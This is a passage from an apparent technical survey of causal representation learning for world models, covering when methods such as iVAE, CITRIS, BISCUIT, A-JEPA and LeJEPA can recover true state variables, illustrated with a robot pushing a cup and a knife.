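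log p_u(sᵢ) = bᵢ(sᵢ) + λᵢ(u) qᵢ(sᵢ)

where bᵢ and qᵢ are fixed functions and only the number λᵢ(u) changes between sessions. The log-probability of an image is the sum of these terms plus a correction for how the mixing function stretches space. Subtract the log-probability of the same image in a reference session. The correction and the bᵢ are the same in both, so they cancel. If a second model with latents zᵢ fits the data equally well, then, again apart from constants,

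Σᵢ αᵢ(u) qᵢ(sᵢ) = Σᵢ α̃ᵢ(u) q̃ᵢ(zᵢ)

where αᵢ(u) is the change in λᵢ since the reference session and the tildes mark the second model. Each further session adds one linear equation. With more sessions than variables, and enough variety in how they differ, we can solve for the q̃ᵢ(zᵢ) and find that they are a linear mixture of the qᵢ(sᵢ). The camera's nonlinearity has gone, and a linear unmixing step can often finish the job.

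The method cannot rule out rotated latents when the sessions differ only in their averages. Moving the cup's usual place to the left shifts the mean of both rotated latents but creates no correlation between them, so Khemakhem and colleagues have to exclude, roughly speaking, cases where only the mean changes. When only the spread changes, qᵢ is a square in the simplest such models, so the method recovers the square of the cup's distance from the middle of the table but not whether the cup is to the left or right.

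For a world model, the natural choice of u is the previous state. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proves component-wise identifiability for a world model trained much like Dreamer. The proof requires that the latents be independent of one another given the previous state, and that their distributions vary enough. Conditional independence, unlike full independence, allows the cup to influence where the knife goes next. But it fails if the cup can knock the knife aside between two frames, because the new positions of both then depend on the same collision.

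### Pairs, interventions and known inputs

If the robot photographs the table before and after nudging the cup, one coordinate of the true state changes, but both rotated latents change, by 0.87 and −0.50 for every unit the cup moves. A method that looks for latents in which few coordinates change between each pair of photographs will reject the rotation, even if both positions are Gaussian.

*Identifiable Representation and Model Learning for Latent Dynamic Systems* (Zhang and Xie, 2024) surveys results of this kind. Pairs of observations are enough to identify the variables if they are independent. The method of Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues allows the variables to cause one another, but it uses counterfactual pairs, in which everything the intervention does not affect, including random noise, stays the same. Perturbing every variable can identify them up to order and scale, with almost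 no assumptions about their distribution. All of these results depend on which things move separately. If the cup and the knife always move together on a tray, the sparsest description of the pairs uses their midpoint, and no pair shows how to split it into the two objects' positions.

Other methods compare unpaired recordings made under different interventions. CITRIS and BISCUIT do this for video, with BISCUIT using actions in place of labelled interventions. Zhang and Xie note that work on unpaired interventions generally assumes that the interventions reach every variable directly. A force does not meet this assumption, because it changes an object's velocity at the next step and its position only at the step after.

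Zhang and Xie handle this case for systems with a known input that the experimenter can set freely in any state. Their method requires the learned dynamics to take a standard form from control theory, in which the input enters at one end of a chain of variables. In the single-input linear case, this recovers the coefficients of the dynamics exactly and the latents up to one common scale factor, without needing noise. But the standard form determines which latents are recovered, and for the pushed object they are its mass times its current position and its mass times its next position. An engineer who wants the velocity has to subtract one from the other, so recovery up to scale may not give her the variables she wanted.

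### Sparse rules, simpler cameras and labels

Training can also favour transition rules with few connections. In the Gaussian example with rates of 0.9 and 0.5, the true rules have two connections, one from each object's position to its own next position. The rotated rules have four, because each latent also helps predict the other. Penalising connections would therefore select the true positions. With equal rates, the rotated rules also have two connections, so the penalty can't distinguish them from the true ones. It also can't separate two variables that have all the same causes and effects, so this method may recover small groups of variables where others recover single ones.

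Restricting the mixing function can make the latents identifiable even from independent images. Hyvärinen notes in *Publications*, an annotated list of his papers, that his 1999 work with Pajunen already proposed an identifiable version of the problem by strongly restricting the nonlinearity. It is hard to find a restriction of the right strength. Requiring the mixing function to preserve lengths and angles locally, so that its matrix of derivatives is orthogonal everywhere, is too strong. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that this permits only rotations, reflections and shifts, which rules out every real camera. More recent results allow mixing functions made of linear pieces, or limit how many observed quantities each variable influences. The second condition is awkward for raw pixels, because a cup and a knife that can each go anywhere on the table will influence the same pixels over a whole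 recording.

Labels are the most direct way to determine a latent. If someone measures the cup's position in enough varied scenes, a network can learn to output that position, and the measurements also fix its sign and scale. Labels for the cup don't help separate the knife from the lamp. If the knife lay beside the cup in every labelled scene, the labels also mislead in the same way as latent 17.

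| What the data contain | What must hold | What can be recovered | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video in time order | Variables evolve independently, with strong non-Gaussian dependence on their own past | Each variable, up to order and a rising or falling transformation | Gaussian variables that change at one shared rate |
| Known sessions or conditions | Independence within each session; more sessions than variables; spreads that change | Each variable, up to order and a transformation that may lose its sign | Only averages change, or variables correlate within a session |
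| Video with actions | Independence given the previous state; enough variability | Each variable, up to order and a one-variable transformation | Objects affect one another between frames |
| Before-and-after pairs | Each variable sometimes changes separately while the rest of the scene stays fixed | At best, each variable up to order and scale | Objects always move together, or the background changes too |
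| Unpaired interventions | Interventions reach every variable directly | Single variables or blocks of them | Some variable is never affected |
| Video with few causal links | Variables differ in their causes or effects | Single variables or small groups | Many links, or variables with identical links |
| Single images, restricted mixing | For example, linear mixing and at most one Gaussian variable | For linear mixing, each variable up to order, sign and scale | The camera violates the restriction |
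| Labels | Labelled variables vary separately | The labelled variables only | Labelled variables always change together |

The robot can push one object and take another picture, so before-and-after pairs are usually the first thing to try. For someone with only old recordings, the first step is to look for sessions that differ in how much each object moved.

### Checking the assumptions on real recordings

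These guarantees rest on assumptions about variables that nobody has observed, but some of the assumptions have consequences that we can test. After fitting an iVAE, an engineer can check whether its latents are independent in sessions held out of training. For a linear system, she can also estimate the rates at which it changes, even from rotated latents, because a rotation does not alter the set of rates. If two rates are equal, time alone will not separate those two directions. An even easier check is to retrain from several random seeds. If the latents differ between runs by more than order and scale, either the data do not determine them or the training has not found the optimum.

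Passing such tests is weaker evidence than failing them. Suppose an operator tends to lay the knife near the cup, and their positions are Gaussian with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0 in one session, 0.5 in the next and 0.9 in a third. The midpoint and the gap are then independent in every session, and their spreads change between sessions as iVAE requires. The method would return functions of the midpoint and the gap from every random seed, and the held-out sessions would confirm their independence. The theorem is correct, but it applies here to the midpoint and the gap rather than to the cup and the knife. Further analysis of the same recordings would not reveal this, but moving the knife once while the cup stays still would, because both latents would change.

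No trained network meets the theorems' other conditions. According to *I Don't Need u* (2021), the iVAE guarantee requires an infinitely flexible generative model, infinite data, the global optimum of the training objective, and an encoder that can represent the true distribution of the latents given an image. So it matters whether a nearly perfect model gives nearly correct latents.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, prove that it does in one setting, a model trained only to predict its own next latents in a world with linear Gaussian dynamics and an invertible camera. Let λ_min and λ_max be the shares of variance that the current state and action can predict in the least and the most predictable directions of the next state. The mean squared error of the latents, after the best rotation, is at most a constant times

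(excess prediction loss due to the encoder) ÷ (λ_min − λ_max²)

provided that the denominator is positive and the excess loss is small compared with it. The square is there because nonlinear functions of the most predictable variable are themselves partly predictable, and could displace a true variable that is harder to predict. If every direction is 80% predictable, the denominator is 0.80 − 0.64 = 0.16. If the least predictable direction falls to 70%, it is 0.06, and the same excess loss permits nearly three times the error. At 60% there is no guarantee at all. An engineer can't simply read the excess loss off a training curve, because the lowest achievable loss depends on the true dynamics. And even a perfect score leaves an arbitrary rotation, so the cup and the knife may still share their latents.

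Learning the transition model also requires actions that vary when the state does not. If the operator nearly always pushes the cup the same way from a given position, a model can be badly wrong about other pushes with almost no increase in training loss. Zhang and colleagues show that the error on such untried actions can exceed the training error by a factor inversely proportional to the variation in the least varied action direction. An engineer can estimate that variation from the action log and the recovered states before trusting any rollout.

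## Recovering causal variables from the effects of actions

Suppose a robot pushes the cup in some frames and the knife in others. A latent that holds only the cup's position departs from its usual course when the cup is pushed, while a latent that mixes the two objects does so after either push. A learning method can use this difference to reject the mixed latent if it has some record of the actions and a transition model that treats each latent separately.

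### Known targets and minimal causal variables

CITRIS, which Phillip Lippe and colleagues published in 2022, needs a detailed record. Each frame comes with a list of intervention targets, with one entry per variable. For example, (1, 0, 0) means that somebody has intervened on the cup since the last frame but not on the knife or the lamp. CITRIS gives each listed variable its own group of latents, adds a leftover group for everything else, and learns which latent belongs where. With superscripts marking time, its transition model is

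p(zᵗ | zᵗ⁻¹, Iᵗ) = p(z_restᵗ | zᵗ⁻¹) × Πᵢ p(z_group iᵗ | zᵗ⁻¹, Iᵢᵗ)

where Iᵢᵗ is the entry for variable i. The cup's group can respond to the previous state and to the cup's entry, but to no other entry. A latent that mixes the cup and the knife responds to two entries, so it fits badly in any group.

A group may hold less than its label suggests. Suppose the interventions slide the cup along the table but never turn it, so the angle of the handle changes just as it would have anyway. The cup's state then splits into two parts:

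p(cupᵗ | zᵗ⁻¹, I) = p(positionᵗ | zᵗ⁻¹, I) × p(angleᵗ | zᵗ⁻¹)

None of the interventions turned the cup, so CITRIS puts the angle in the leftover group. The position is the minimal causal variable, the part of a variable that interventions affect, and the guarantee covers only such parts. An engineer who reads the cup's group as "the cup" would therefore look for the handle in the wrong place. If some interventions had turned the cup, CITRIS would have put the angle in the cup's group.

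### Learning which variables an action touched

Somebody has to supply the targets, and a robot's log usually contains motor commands, not a list of the objects they affected. Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2023), in *BISCUIT*, do without the list. They need only some record of the action, Rᵗ, such as the position of a robot arm or of a click on a screen. They assume that the action affects each variable through a hidden switch Iᵢᵗ, which is 1 if the action touched the variable and 0 if it did not:

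p(Sᵗ | Sᵗ⁻¹, Rᵗ) = Πᵢ p(Sᵢᵗ | Sᵗ⁻¹, Iᵢᵗ), with Iᵢᵗ = fᵢ(Rᵗ, Sᵗ⁻¹)

The switch depends on the previous state as well as the action, because a sweep of the arm hits the cup only if the cup is in the way. The switches together form a binary mask over the variables, and BISCUIT learns the mask and the variables at the same time:

1. Train an autoencoder on single images, so that it compresses each image into a short code e and rebuilds the image from it. The code had 32 numbers in one of the paper's experiments and 40 in another.
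2. Pass the code through a normalizing flow, a network made of invertible layers, to get equally many latents z. The flow can rearrange the information in the code but can't lose any.
3. For each latent, have a small network compute a mask entry from the action and the previous latents.
4. Have a second small network predict a bell curve for the latent's next value from the previous latents and that one mask entry.
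5. Adjust the flow and the small networks to maximise the likelihood of the recordings.

The likelihood of one step is

log p(eᵗ | eᵗ⁻¹, Rᵗ) = Σᵢ log p(zᵢᵗ | zᵗ⁻¹, Îᵢᵗ) + log |det(∂zᵗ/∂eᵗ)|

where Îᵢᵗ is the learned mask entry. The last term accounts for how the flow stretches space. Without it, the flow could raise the likelihood simply by squeezing every latent towards a single value.

The important restriction, in the fourth step, is that the action affects a latent only through one binary entry, so from any given state there are at most two possible distributions for that latent's next value. In practice, Lippe and colleagues let the entry vary smoothly at first and make it more nearly binary during training, because forcing it to be binary from the start gave worse results. They also use more latents than there are variables and expect the extra ones to end up empty.

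### Why the mask rules out a rotation

Suppose the positions of the cup and the knife have Gaussian noise of equal variance, and a push raises an object's expected position by 1. The 30-degree rotation from earlier gives these expected values, measured from where the objects would be without a push:

| Action | Cup | Knife | z₁ | z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push the cup | 1 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.50 |
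| Push the knife | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Push both | 1 | 1 | 1.37 | 0.37 |

Each true position takes two values, which one binary entry can describe, but each rotated latent takes four. Only rotations by multiples of 90 degrees keep two values per latent, and these merely swap the variables or change their signs.

A rival model might try to escape by using a different mask. Say its first entry is 1 when the robot pushes exactly one object, and its second is 1 whenever the robot pushes the knife. Let a be the factor by which a push changes the probability density of the cup's new position, let b be the same factor for the knife, and let â and b̂ be the factors for the rival's two latents. Comparing each action with doing nothing cancels the stretching due to the camera, which leaves

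- push the cup: a = â
- push the knife: b = âb̂
- push both: ab = b̂

Substituting the first and third into the second gives b = a²b, so a = 1 everywhere. The rival can therefore match the data only if pushing the cup has no effect on it.

The general theorem requires every variable to have a distinct interaction pattern, meaning that for any previous state, whether the action affected one variable must not fully determine whether it affected another. This requirement also excludes variables that no action affects. The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) attributes the result mainly to the binary switches and these patterns.

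With more than two variables, the effects of the actions must also vary enough. Let Δᵢ be the log-probability of variable i's new value if the action touched it, minus the log-probability if it did not. One of two conditions must hold:

- Δᵢ is curved as a function of the new value, for example because a touch changes the spread as well as the average.
- The slope of Δᵢ depends on the previous state, and does so differently for each variable. (Formally, with K variables, the slopes at some K + 1 previous states must form linearly independent vectors.)

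For Gaussian noise with a fixed variance σ², Δᵢ is a straight line with slope (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ², where μ₁ and μ₀ are the expected values with and without a touch. A robot that always pushes an object by 5 cm therefore fails both conditions. Two such actions can only shift the state within a plane, however many variables there are, so other solutions remain possible. A robot that puts each object back at a fixed spot can satisfy the second condition, because the size of the shift depends on where the object was.

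If the conditions hold, any model that matches the true distribution of the next image, given the last image and the action, recovers the true variables, though their order may differ and each may be transformed separately. The theorem also assumes that no two states produce the same image, that there are no hidden common causes, and that variables influence one another only from one frame to the next.

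Recovering the variables can take few actions. With Q actions, including doing nothing, each variable has a string of Q zeros and ones showing which actions affect it. Constant strings are useless, and swapping the zeros and ones in a string gives the same pattern, so 2^(Q−1) − 1 patterns remain. Each variable needs a different pattern, so K variables need at least ⌊log₂ K⌋ + 2 actions. Five are enough for the ten numbers that describe the robot's table, whereas Lippe and colleagues put the requirement for iVAE at 2K + 1 conditions, or 21. The lower figure assumes that the variables an action affects do not depend on the state. With a sweeping arm they do, and the number may be much higher.

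### A cup and a knife on one tray

Suppose the robot can move only a tray that carries both the cup and the knife. Each push raises both expected positions by 1. It also raises the expected values of the rotated latents, z₁ by 1.37 and z₂ by 0.37, so a single mask entry recording whether the tray was pushed describes the effect on all of them. Every other rotation fits too. Differences in how quickly the two objects drift do not help tell the rotations apart, because BISCUIT lets each latent depend on all the previous ones.

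One more action solves the problem. If the robot sometimes moves the cup by itself, the patterns over "nothing", "tray" and "cup alone" are 0, 1, 1 for the cup and 0, 1, 0 for the knife, so the two can be told apart without the robot ever moving the knife alone.

### Coloured tiles, a robot hand and a kitchen

Lippe and colleagues tested BISCUIT in three simulated environments. They matched each variable to one latent and computed R², the share of the variable's variance that the latent explains. They also recorded the highest R² any other latent reached for that variable, which should be zero. The table shows both scores averaged over the variables, along with the best matched score among three earlier methods, including iVAE.

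| Environment | BISCUIT, matched latent | BISCUIT, best other latent | Best earlier method, matched latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured tiles, 6 variables | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| Coloured tiles, 9 variables | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Robot hand and cube | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Kitchen | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.63 |

In the first environment, an arm moves over a picture made of tiles, whose colours are a scrambled function of the variables. Touching a tile resets the expected value of one variable to zero. When the experimenters cut the number of actions to the theoretical minimum, four for six variables and five for nine, the matched scores stayed the same. The learned masks agreed with the true ones at an F1 score of 98%, a measure that penalises both missed and false detections. The test images used independently sampled variables, so correlations could not have hidden a learned variable that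 mixed several true ones. But this environment was built to satisfy the theorem, so the scores mainly show that ordinary training can come close to what the theorem guarantees.

The robot hand does not meet the theorem's assumptions, because the effect of touching the cube depends on the finger's speed and direction. BISCUIT still learned roughly when contact happened. Its mask had F1 scores of 45% to 50% for the contacts that changed the fingertips' colours, which occurred in about 5% of frames, and it often switched on one frame early. The comparison with earlier methods is less informative here, because much of the gap may come from BISCUIT's separately trained autoencoder rather than its mask. The autoencoder reproduced the cube and the arms, which the earlier methods' reconstructions left out.

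In the kitchen, the action record is the position of a click on an object, and the 18 variables include the microwave's door, four stove burners and the positions of an egg and a plate. The score of 0.96 covers ten units, because the evaluation treats everything about the egg as one variable and everything about the plate as another. (The evaluation likewise combines the cube's position, rotation and velocity, which always change through the same contacts.) BISCUIT failed to separate the egg from the plate and gave them a single mask entry, even though a click selects only one of them. Lippe and colleagues suggest that the two are too strongly related, since they can't overlap and the robot can hold only one at a time. BISCUIT did separate the microwave's variables, although they strictly break the condition on patterns because no click can start the microwave while its door is open. The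 condition is therefore a poor predictor of which variables will be hard to separate in practice.

They also swapped latents between images, a kind of test the group introduced with CITRIS. When they combined the stove's latent from one image with the remaining latents from another, they got a picture of a raw egg above a lit burner. The simulator never produces this scene, because the egg cooks as soon as the burner comes on.

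### Action-conditioned JEPAs

BISCUIT needs an autoencoder. Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, ask when a JEPA can recover the same variables without a decoder. Their encoder maps each image to d latents between 0 and 1, and their training loss is

L = −E[log p(zᵗ | zᵗ⁻¹, aᵗ⁻¹)] − λH(zᵗ)

The first term rewards good prediction. H is the entropy of the latents, which measures how widely they spread out. Rewarding it prevents collapse. As in BISCUIT, the transition model predicts each latent separately, given the previous state and the action.

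The theorem requires 2d + 1 actions that change the transitions in sufficiently different ways, instead of a binary mask. For each action, the first and second derivatives of each of the d variables' log-probability with respect to its new value give 2d numbers. Subtracting the numbers for a reference action from those for each of the other 2d actions gives a square matrix, which must be invertible. If it is, and the camera is smooth and invertible, a perfect minimum of the loss recovers the variables up to their order and a separate transformation of each one. Liu and colleagues describe this as the first component-wise guarantee for a JEPA.

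The condition is demanding. For Gaussian transitions with mean f and variance σ², the two derivatives are −(s − f)/σ² and −1/σ². If no action changes the variance, the second derivatives cancel in every subtraction, half the matrix is zero, and the theorem does not apply. The actions therefore have to change how unpredictable each variable is, in different ways for different variables. A hard shove may do this, since it leaves the cup's resting place less certain than a gentle one does, but flipping a switch may not. BISCUIT's second condition covers noise of fixed variance. However, Liu and colleagues allow an action to have any number of different effects on a variable, rather than the two BISCUIT allows.

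The entropy term restricts the guarantee to true variables that are independent within each frame. The guarantee is for λ greater than 1, where the optimum in the proof has latents spread uniformly over all combinations of values. This makes the latents independent within each frame, so if each one also holds one variable, the true variables must be independent too. If a cup and a knife usually lie together, their positions are not independent, and no encoder reaches the optimum that the proof relies on.

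The practical version, A-JEPA, replaces the entropy with a contrastive term, which penalises the model for giving high probability to next states taken from other recordings. The loss gives weight α to prediction and 1 − α to this term, so λ corresponds to (1 − α)/α, though only roughly, because the contrastive term equals the entropy only in a limit. On synthetic data, recovery was best near α = 0.51, where this ratio is 0.96, and poor below α = 0.50, where the ratio exceeds 1. The good results therefore seem to come from just outside the range that the theorem covers.

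Liu and colleagues measure recovery by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the average correlation between latents and true variables after the best one-to-one matching. With five variables, MCC rose from 0.857 with five different action settings to 0.959 with fifty. The theorem requires eleven, so recovery was already fairly good below the threshold and kept improving above it. Recovery was worse when actions changed only the averages or only the variances. Hiding parts of the observation reduced MCC from 0.958 to 0.531. In these simulations each action stayed fixed for an episode of 2,000 samples, so it resembled a recording session with its own conditions more than a single push.

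In four visual control tasks, A-JEPA had a higher MCC than Maes and colleagues' LeWorldModel and than PLDM, another JEPA. On a task in which a robot arm moves a cube, a small network could read the state from PLDM's latents with an R² of 0.989, but PLDM's MCC was only 0.485 because the latents mixed the state variables together. The training runs used to choose the number of latents give an idea of how A-JEPA's recovery varies by task, with scores of 0.926 for a two-jointed arm, 0.865 for the cube task and 0.620 for Push-T. On the cube task, the cube's height and the gripper's opening were the hardest to recover.

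A-JEPA also learns which latents influence which. For the two-jointed arm, changing the latent matched to the inner joint altered both joints in the model's prediction, while changing the one matched to the outer joint altered mainly that joint. This agrees with the mechanics of an arm but is weak evidence about causal direction, because the transition model puts the latents in a fixed order and lets each one influence only itself and later ones. The outer joint's latent came later, so it could not have influenced the inner joint's latent, whatever the data contained. The ordering also rules out mutual influence, as on a table where the cup and the knife can each knock the other.

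### Pushes that depend on where the cup is

A model that fits every recording can still be badly wrong about untried pushes. Suppose the cup's next position is 0.9c + 0.5a, where c is its current position and a is the push, and the operator always chooses a = −c to bring the cup back toward the middle. The next position in the recordings is then always 0.4c. A model in which pushes do nothing and the cup drifts back by itself also predicts 0.4c, so it fits the recordings perfectly. But if the robot pushes a cup at the middle (c = 0) by 1, the cup moves to 0.5, while this model predicts that it stays at 0.

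Zhang and colleagues assume a linear rule with Gaussian noise,

zᵗ⁺¹ = Azᵗ + Baᵗ + noise

and they prove that a perfectly trained predictor recovers both A and B, up to the same rotation as the latents, if the latents meet the predictability condition described earlier and the action varies in every direction once the state is fixed. To see how much variation is enough, they consider an operator who follows the policy

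aᵗ = √(1 − σ²) Kzᵗ + σ × (random noise)

If K preserves lengths, the overall spread of the actions is the same for every σ, so a histogram of the logged actions would not reveal a low σ. At σ = 0.2, only 4% of the variance in the actions is independent of the state, so by the inverse relation given earlier, the error on freely chosen actions can be 25 times the excess training error. At σ = 0, the recordings determine only the combination A + BK.

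The pattern also held for two-dimensional states seen through four nonlinear distortions. At σ = 0, predictions were accurate for the operator's own actions but badly wrong for others, although the error in the latents was low throughout. As σ increased, a planner using the model ended much closer to its goals.

Zhang and colleagues' guarantee about the latents is weaker than BISCUIT's. Their predictor handles the whole state at once, so it cannot rule out that the learned latents are a rotation of the true ones. BISCUIT and A-JEPA require both varied actions and separate prediction of each latent. Zhang and colleagues adapt their objective from LeJEPA, which leaves the same rotation unresolved.

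| Method | Record of actions | Main conditions | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CITRIS | The variables that each intervention targeted | No two variables always targeted together | The part of each variable that interventions affect |
| BISCUIT | Any description of the action | Distinct patterns; two modes per variable; effects that vary | Each variable, up to order and a one-variable transformation |
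| A-JEPA | The action | 2d + 1 actions that change averages and variances differently | Each variable, up to order and a one-variable transformation |
| Zhang and colleagues | The action | Linear Gaussian dynamics; actions that vary when the state does not | The whole state up to rotation, and the effects of actions |

### Collecting the recordings

Meeting these requirements depends largely on how the robot's operator chooses actions. A skilled operator who does the sensible thing in every situation produces poor training data. If each state always leads to the same action, BISCUIT's training data contain only one mask for each state, and no two variables can have distinct patterns. The simplest remedy is to replace some of the operator's choices with random ones, including doing nothing.

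It also helps to write down the suspected patterns before recording. For the robot's table, this could be a grid with a row for each variable and a column for each action. If two rows are identical or exact opposites, the recordings will fail to separate those variables, and the operator can add an action that affects only one of them. A row of zeros means the robot needs a new way to affect that variable. For A-JEPA, the operator would also want pushes of different strengths, while a standard push is closer to BISCUIT's assumption of two modes.

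The log has to contain enough detail to work out what the action touched. In the robot-hand experiment, Lippe and colleagues recorded nine joint angles at both the current and the previous step, because one set of angles would not have shown how fast the fingers were moving. The camera also has to be fast enough, because at low frame rates a cause and its effect can fall within the same time step, as Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues point out in *Causal Representation Learning for Instantaneous and Temporal Effects in Interactive Systems*. If the cup hits the knife between two frames, a push aimed at the cup appears to touch both. Their extension of CITRIS can handle effects within a time step but still needs known targets.

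BISCUIT recovers the variables in an unknown order, but even a few labels can help identify them. Lippe and colleagues suggest labelling which variable the robot touched in a few samples, then comparing these labels with the learned masks to match each latent to its variable. A later language interface built on BISCUIT also relied on labelled examples for this purpose. The masks need recorded actions as input, so researchers who have only video without action records must look for separation in the latents' own statistics.

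## Separating the variables of a model trained only by prediction

LeJEPA, which Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun published in 2025, trains on pairs of related images, such as two nearby frames of a video, and needs no record of the actions. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that in a world with simple enough statistics, LeJEPA's latents are the true variables up to a rotation. A single latent can therefore still mix the cup with the knife. DSReg, Zheng and colleagues' method, removes the rotation by examining which parts of the image each latent affects.

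### How LeJEPA undoes the camera

Let s be the true variables and h(s) the latents that the encoder produces from their image. LeJEPA keeps the latents of one frame close to those of the next, while requiring the latents over the whole recording to be independent standard Gaussians:

minimise E‖h(sₜ₊₁) − h(sₜ)‖², with h(s) ~ N(0, I)

In the world that Klindt and colleagues study, there are N independent Gaussian variables, each with a variance of 1, and all of them drift at the same rate:

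sₜ₊₁ = ρsₜ + √(1 − ρ²) × noise

They prove that the loss is at least 2(1 − ρ)N and reaches this minimum only if h(s) = Qs, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. This holds however nonlinear the camera's mapping is, as long as the encoder can invert it.

The proof depends on how quickly different functions of the state change. Because the latents have a fixed variance, keeping consecutive values close is the same as making them highly correlated. Suppose ρ is 0.9 and c is the cup's position. A latent equal to c has a correlation of 0.9 from one frame to the next. For a latent based on c², the correlation falls to 0.81, because the expected square of the next position is 0.81c² + 0.19. For a cubic feature, it is 0.73. The product of the cup's and the knife's positions also counts as quadratic and has a correlation of 0.81.

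Any latent is a sum of a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. If these parts are Hermite polynomials, a standard family for Gaussian variables, they are uncorrelated with one another, even across frames. With w₁, w₂ and w₃ for their shares of the latent's variance, the correlation between frames is

0.9w₁ + 0.81w₂ + 0.73w₃ + …

A latent with 20% of its variance in the quadratic part therefore gets 0.882. Only a purely linear latent reaches 0.9, so training completely removes the camera's distortion. But every linear mixture also reaches 0.9, including the 0.87c + 0.50k from the earlier example, and the loss does not favour c over the mixture.

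Real training stops short of the minimum. Let δ be the gap between the loss and its lowest possible value for latents with the same total variance, and let ε measure how far their covariance matrix is from the identity. Klindt and colleagues prove that for some rotation Q,

E‖h(s) − Qs‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)², where D = δ ÷ (2ρ(1 − ρ))

For the robot's table, with ten variables and ρ = 0.9, the minimum loss is about 2. If training ends with a loss 0.018 above this minimum, D is 0.018 ÷ 0.18 = 0.1. With ε = 0.05, the total squared error is at most 0.1 + 0.15² ≈ 0.12, about 1% of the variables' total variance of 10. If the frames were closer together, with ρ = 0.99, the error could be as large as 1.83, or 18% of the variance, for the same gap in loss.

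In simulations that satisfied the assumptions, the latents and the true variables were almost exactly linearly related, with an R² above 0.999 for every size from 2 to 4,096 variables. The largest size needed bigger training batches, and with the usual batches its R² fell to 0.66. The encoder's architecture matched the simulated camera, so these tests show that training can find the optimum when the network can represent it.

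Unlike a world model that takes actions as input, LeJEPA has no transition model. Adding one hardly changed how well the variables were recovered in a test with eight of them. R² was 0.989 without a transition model, 0.987 with a linear one and 0.988 with a small neural network. No theorem guarantees recovery with the neural network, because a flexible transition model could compensate for a distorted encoder.

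### Why goal-directed recordings broke it

The theorem requires the true variables to be Gaussian. If the latents must be exactly Gaussian, this is obvious, since no rotation of non-Gaussian variables is Gaussian. The theorem's proof uses only the weaker condition that the latents are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Klindt and colleagues prove that even under this condition, the Gaussian is the only distribution in their class of worlds for which the best latents are always linear in the true variables.

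For other distributions, a variable's slowest-changing feature still only rises or only falls as the variable increases, but it follows a curve instead of a straight line. Suppose a cup wanders at random along a table one metre long, turning back at the ends, and is equally likely to be anywhere. Its slowest feature is then cos(πc), where c is its distance in metres from one end. Moving the cup 10 cm near the middle changes this feature about six times as much as moving it 10 cm inward from an end.

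Gaussian variables are an obstacle in linear ICA, but here they make it possible to undo the nonlinear mapping from variables to observations. The variables can still be recovered only up to a rotation, the same ambiguity that prevents linear ICA from separating Gaussian variables.

The variables must also change at similar speeds. In the earlier example, the cup's position had a correlation of 0.9 between frames, and the knife's had 0.5. The square of the cup's position has a correlation of 0.81, which is still higher than the knife's. If the model has two latents and training only requires them to be uncorrelated, it gets the lowest loss by storing the cup's position and its square and leaving out the knife. Klindt and colleagues saw this kind of substitution in simulations with unequal speeds. To prevent it, the fastest variable has to be more predictable than the square of the slowest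 one, as in the bound of Zhang and colleagues.

An older method benefits when the variables change at different speeds. It extracts the slowest variable, removes every function of that variable from the data, and repeats. This recovers the individual variables and not just a rotation of them, but errors build up with each round, and Klindt and colleagues put the method's practical limit at about six variables.

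They also tested LeJEPA on images of Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. When they sampled the joint angles from a Gaussian world with ρ = 0.99, the latents were close to a linear function of the angles (R² = 0.95). When they instead took image pairs from 10,000 episodes in which a trained policy moved the arm towards targets, a linear function of the angles never explained more than half of the variance in the latents. With paired frames eight apart, a linear probe could still read the two angles from the latents with R² of 0.80 and 0.78, but with adjacent frames it reached 0.71 for one joint and could not read the other.

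The experiment shows that the same arm, seen through the same camera, can give good or bad latents depending on what moves it. It does not isolate the cause, because the policy's data were non-Gaussian, the joints moved at different speeds, and the angles wrapped around at their limits. Klindt and colleagues suggest collecting data with something close to a random walk, which fits the earlier advice to mix random actions into an operator's recordings.

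### Planning with a rotated state

The remaining rotation may not affect the robot's planning. Klindt and colleagues consider a planner that minimises a total cost over a sequence of actions, and assume that rotating every state, along with any goal, leaves the cost unchanged. Squared distance to a goal is such a cost, since rotation preserves distances. If the latents are exactly Qs and the transition model is correct in those latents, planning with them gives the same best actions and the same cost as planning with the true variables.

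The proof is short. A sequence of actions that leads through the true states s₁, s₂, s₃ leads through the latent states Qs₁, Qs₂, Qs₃. Every step costs the same in both descriptions, so every plan does, and so the cheapest plan is the same. (The theorem takes the transition model as given.)

To test this on Reacher, the researchers drew a straight line in latent space between a start and a goal and retrieved the recorded images closest to it. Across 30 pairs of starts and goals, paths from the encoder trained on Gaussian data had no higher cost, within statistical error, than straight lines between the true joint angles. Paths from the encoder trained on the policy's episodes had a higher cost.

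A state can therefore be useful without being readable. This becomes a problem when the planner's objective concerns only one object. Suppose an engineer wants the knife to stay where it is and penalises the square of the second latent, believing that it represents the knife's position. With the 30-degree rotation, moving the knife by 1 from the middle of the table adds a penalty of 0.75, but moving the cup by 1 also adds 0.25. The planner will avoid useful movements of the cup, and it may also move the knife without penalty by sliding both objects in a way that keeps the latent at zero.

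### Dependency footprints

Since the statistics of the latents can't reveal the rotation, DSReg looks for it in the images. Moving the cup changes the pixels around the cup, and moving the knife changes those around the knife. A latent that mixes the two changes both sets of pixels. DSReg chooses the rotation for which each latent affects as little of the image as possible:

1. Train LeJEPA, rescale the latents so that they are uncorrelated with a variance of 1, and freeze the encoder.
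2. Pick some frames from the recording as anchors. The researchers typically used 128 or 256.
3. For each anchor a, find the frames with the most similar latents. Fit a linear regression that predicts how the image differs from the anchor's image, given how the latents differ. This gives a matrix Bₐ with a row for each observed quantity and a column for each latent.
4. Find the rotation R that minimises the sum of the absolute values of all entries in BₐRᵀ, averaged over the anchors.
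5. Use Rh(s) as the new latents.

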